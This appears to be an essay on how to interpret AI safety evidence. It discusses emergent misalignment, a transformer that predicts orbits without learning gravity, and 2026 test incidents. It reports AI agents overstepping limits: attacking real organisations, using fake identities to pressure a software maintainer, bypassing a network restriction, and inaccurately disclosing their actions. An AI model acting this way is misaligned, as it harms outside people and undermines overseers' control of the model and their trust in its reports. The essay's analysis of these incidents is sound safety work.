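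Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that is hard to explain with the persona account. They found similar features in four models and could produce misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening individual features. When they searched a million web documents for the likely origin of the features, they found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. If reading about villains were enough, the documents should also have reliably caused misalignment. A defender of the persona account can reply that the model has to practise answering as the villain. This change is respectable by Lakatos's test for rescues, because researchers can check it by rewriting the stories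 in different formats.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* treats the effect as ordinary generalisation and looks for its cause in how the fine-tuning data resemble what the original model already represents. This may be compatible with the persona account, since it could explain why certain data activate the pattern that the persona account describes inside the model. The data-centred approach would have an advantage if its measurements could predict, before any fine-tuning, which datasets will cause broad harm. Until one of the accounts can do that reliably, emergent misalignment is good evidence against the narrow-change hypothesis but only moderate evidence for any replacement.

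### Accurate orbits and the wrong force law

In another case, researchers stated the hypothesis before they tested it. Developers train *foundation models* on large amounts of data and then adapt them to many tasks, partly in the hope that a model that learns to predict sequences will also learn the principles behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions from earlier ones. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

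They then fine-tuned the model to give the force on a planet instead of its position. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 simulated solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three did not contain the distance. The program found Newton's law every time when it was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

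Accurate predictions were therefore poor evidence that this model had learned the law of gravity, just as a good fit from epicycles is poor evidence that planets move on them. Vafa and colleagues suggest that such models learn only as much as the next prediction requires. They tested this on the board game Othello by fine-tuning models to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The models often got the board wrong but the legal next moves right. They were also more likely to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same moves.

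One reason not to read much more into the orbit result is that the simulation left out the planets' pulls on one another, so each planet repeated an ellipse. Kepler could describe such orbits without a law of force. Astronomers needed Newton's law for the effects the simulation omitted, such as the other planets' pulls on Mercury. Learning about gravity would help a model more if it were trained on planets that noticeably disturb one another.

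The question about force may also have been unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path around a much heavier sun barely depends on that mass, so the positions probably gave the model little information about it. The comparison model received the masses directly. Asking for the planet's acceleration would be a better test, because the positions determine it. Still, the missing mass doesn't explain why distance was absent from three of the formulas, since the model could compute distances from the positions.

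The five formulas may describe five sets of mistakes rather than five laws that the model used, because a program that searches for a formula will return one even if the answers it is matching are mostly errors. Vafa and colleagues write only that the model behaves "as if" it constructs different laws. They also cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits, using a different kind of network that had his laws of motion built in.

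Still Water's *Ptolemaic Thinking in the Age of AI* goes much further than the experiment allows when it concludes that all transformers are "overfitted to their data" and that the next Copernicus will not be an AI. An overfitted model predicts new cases badly, but this one predicted the orbits in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly. Its failure on a different task is a serious weakness, but one small model trained on isolated orbits can't show what every transformer can learn.

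### When AI agents reached real systems

In July 2026, several OpenAI models gained access to the internet and to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI said that the models were operating under reduced safeguards and that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment, so Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise. OpenAI reported a similar fault in tests of its models by the same outside firm that had tested Claude.

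On this explanation, the incidents were artifacts of faulty tests. The other reading is that the models do not reliably stay within what people have authorised them to do. Both can be partly true, because a misconfigured environment explains how a model reached a real system but not what it did after seeing signs that the system was real. Three Claude models responded differently to such signs. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached real systems and continued. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. The newest, a research prototype, stopped, although later than Anthropic would have liked. Three cases are too few to rank the models, but their different responses indicate that the fault alone did not determine what they did.

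AISI's tests provide better evidence, because the agents did not have to break out of anything. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

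Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not independent and these rates are less informative than they look.

AISI listed features of the test that may have contributed. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. Some agents with a solvable task also went beyond that scope, which suggests that the error was not the whole cause.

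Another possible excuse is that the agent thought the people it targeted were simulated. In August, AISI could not tell how far the agent believed this. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments in simulated copies of the original test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* explains that the researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people.

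An unavoidable weakness of these experiments is that the people in them really were simulated, so a model that saw through the simulation would have been right to say so. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the reasons Mythos 5 gave were invalid. The Indian Express adds that the model never erred in the other direction by wrongly concluding that a target was real. This pattern looks more like an excuse than an honest error, although a model that had correctly detected the simulation would also tend to conclude that targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model mentions a simulation. That seems right, because otherwise the same excuse could be used to dismiss every bad result from a simulated test.

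AISI had also not told the agents to avoid using the internet against people or deceiving them. The institute says it had previously been unclear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Later simulations with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggest that instructions are not always enough. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra sometimes continued after AISI had told it that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was tested in a smaller set of runs.

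*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran its own tests on the July case and called the behaviour severe. Anthropic restarted models from one point in the original record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in between 0 and 13% (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The situation alone therefore did not produce the attack. But AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been better trained or more aware that they were being tested.

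A faulty connection to the internet is also a poor explanation for OpenAI's results with a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. The press reports contain few details of the tests and no figures for how often this happened, so outsiders can't judge how large the problem was. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model, so its decision to shelve it is more persuasive than a reassuring result would have been.

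The evidence counts against the assumption that alignment training makes a capable agent respect unstated limits. It gives little support to the stronger claim that these models have hostile aims of their own, since AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete their task. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), presumably after the spirit who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* emphasises that the testers had created a path for an attack, and that models do not necessarily go rogue on their own. This fairly describes the July test, but the path was open to all seven models and only two took it.

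### Predictions, excuses and good news

Testers can make such results easier to interpret by writing down their predictions and assumptions beforehand. Before its July test, AISI could have written that no agent would act against anyone outside the exercise, assuming the task was solvable and the prompt was correct. When an agent did, the testers would have had a list of assumptions to check, and nobody could have added a forgotten one later to save the prediction. AISI now checks that its tasks are correctly specified and that agents can solve them by the intended route.

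Each excuse then needs its own test, in which the testers change only one thing. Editing the summaries was such a test for the claim that Mythos 5 had mistaken its targets for simulated people. Repairing the prompt, adding rules and restricting the internet all at once might well have stopped the attacks, but nobody would have learned why they happened.

The rival explanation should also be specific enough for a test to refute it. "The model is misaligned" fits almost any bad behaviour. "The model exceeds its stated limits more often when a task is hard, even if it can solve the task within them" implies a pattern testers can look for. If violations disappear once the limits are clear and the task is solvable, this explanation is wrong.

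Results that are still unexplained belong in a permanent record. Anthropic found its three incidents only because it could search 141,006 old runs, and AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. Anthropic's incident rate was about one in 47,000 runs, but this does not measure how often the models would misbehave if given the opportunity, since most of those runs may not have offered one. A good record therefore includes the conditions of each test as well as what went wrong.

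Reassuring results need the same scrutiny. The five other models in AISI's test had no violations in 44 runs, or about nine runs each if the runs were evenly divided. A model with Mythos 5's violation rate, 9 in 43 runs, would still have about a one in eight chance of completing nine independent runs without a violation. The clean record is therefore encouraging about the group but weak evidence about any one model.

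Across its alignment tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules, while AISI's simulations found more attacks by Astra. Both findings could be true, because a model can improve on average and get worse in one kind of situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's testing, now warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Testers could check whether the good results are real by examining how Astra behaves when it gives no sign of recognising a test, and whether OpenAI's tests include situations like AISI's.

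### Acting before anyone has an explanation

People can act on a surprising result before they decide what it means. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the evaluation runs and isolated the machines, though investigating why the agent had behaved that way would take months. The physicists at OPERA could spend months looking for a timing fault because nobody would be hurt if they left the question open, whereas an agent that is attacking a real project can do damage in the meantime.

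A simple calculation shows why the standards for belief and action differ. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm that a precaution would prevent if it is, and C the loss that the precaution causes. The precaution is worth taking if p × H is greater than C. If a pause causes a loss of 1 unit and would prevent a harm of 50, it is worth taking at any probability above 2%. A probability just above 2% can therefore be enough to justify stopping a test, though it is too low to justify announcing a discovery.

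OpenAI gave an early warning of this kind about GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model at that level could, with suitable tools, find unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems and attack them without human help. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had met the threshold. The warning was correct, but one case is not enough to estimate how often such warnings will be right.

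OpenAI went further after another incident on 20 September, pausing training, testing and other work with tools for its most capable models. An agent in training had bypassed a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system flagged the incident after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, before the wider pause. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

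Most surprises in science turn out to be errors, which is the first argument against acting early. At a threshold of 2%, about 49 of every 50 alarms could be false. The calculation allows for these false alarms, but people may start to ignore the alarms, and then the precautions stop working. Critics have already accused AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of their own models. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* notes that this charge is harder to make against AISI, which is part of the government and has no model to sell.

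Delay also has harms that are easy to leave out of C. While a model that can find weaknesses in software is on hold, defenders can't use it to help repair them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes a related trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. Stricter limits may make a model safer but cause it to finish fewer tasks.

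A broad precaution can prevent people from explaining the anomaly, as throwing out the fruit flies would have. If a company stops all work with a model, it can't find out which condition caused the behaviour. AISI avoided this problem by studying Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the test, where the model could repeat the behaviour without reaching anyone.

These objections justify requiring stronger evidence for more burdensome precautions, but they don't justify waiting for a full explanation before acting. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. This is a small burden, so even weak evidence was enough to support it. A long halt to training is far more disruptive and should need stronger evidence the longer it lasts. A company that halts training should also state which results would end the halt. According to Eastern Eye, OpenAI will continue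 its pause until it is confident that it has additional safeguards and better alignment. Without a stated test for that confidence, outsiders can't tell whether the company has resumed too early or waited too long.
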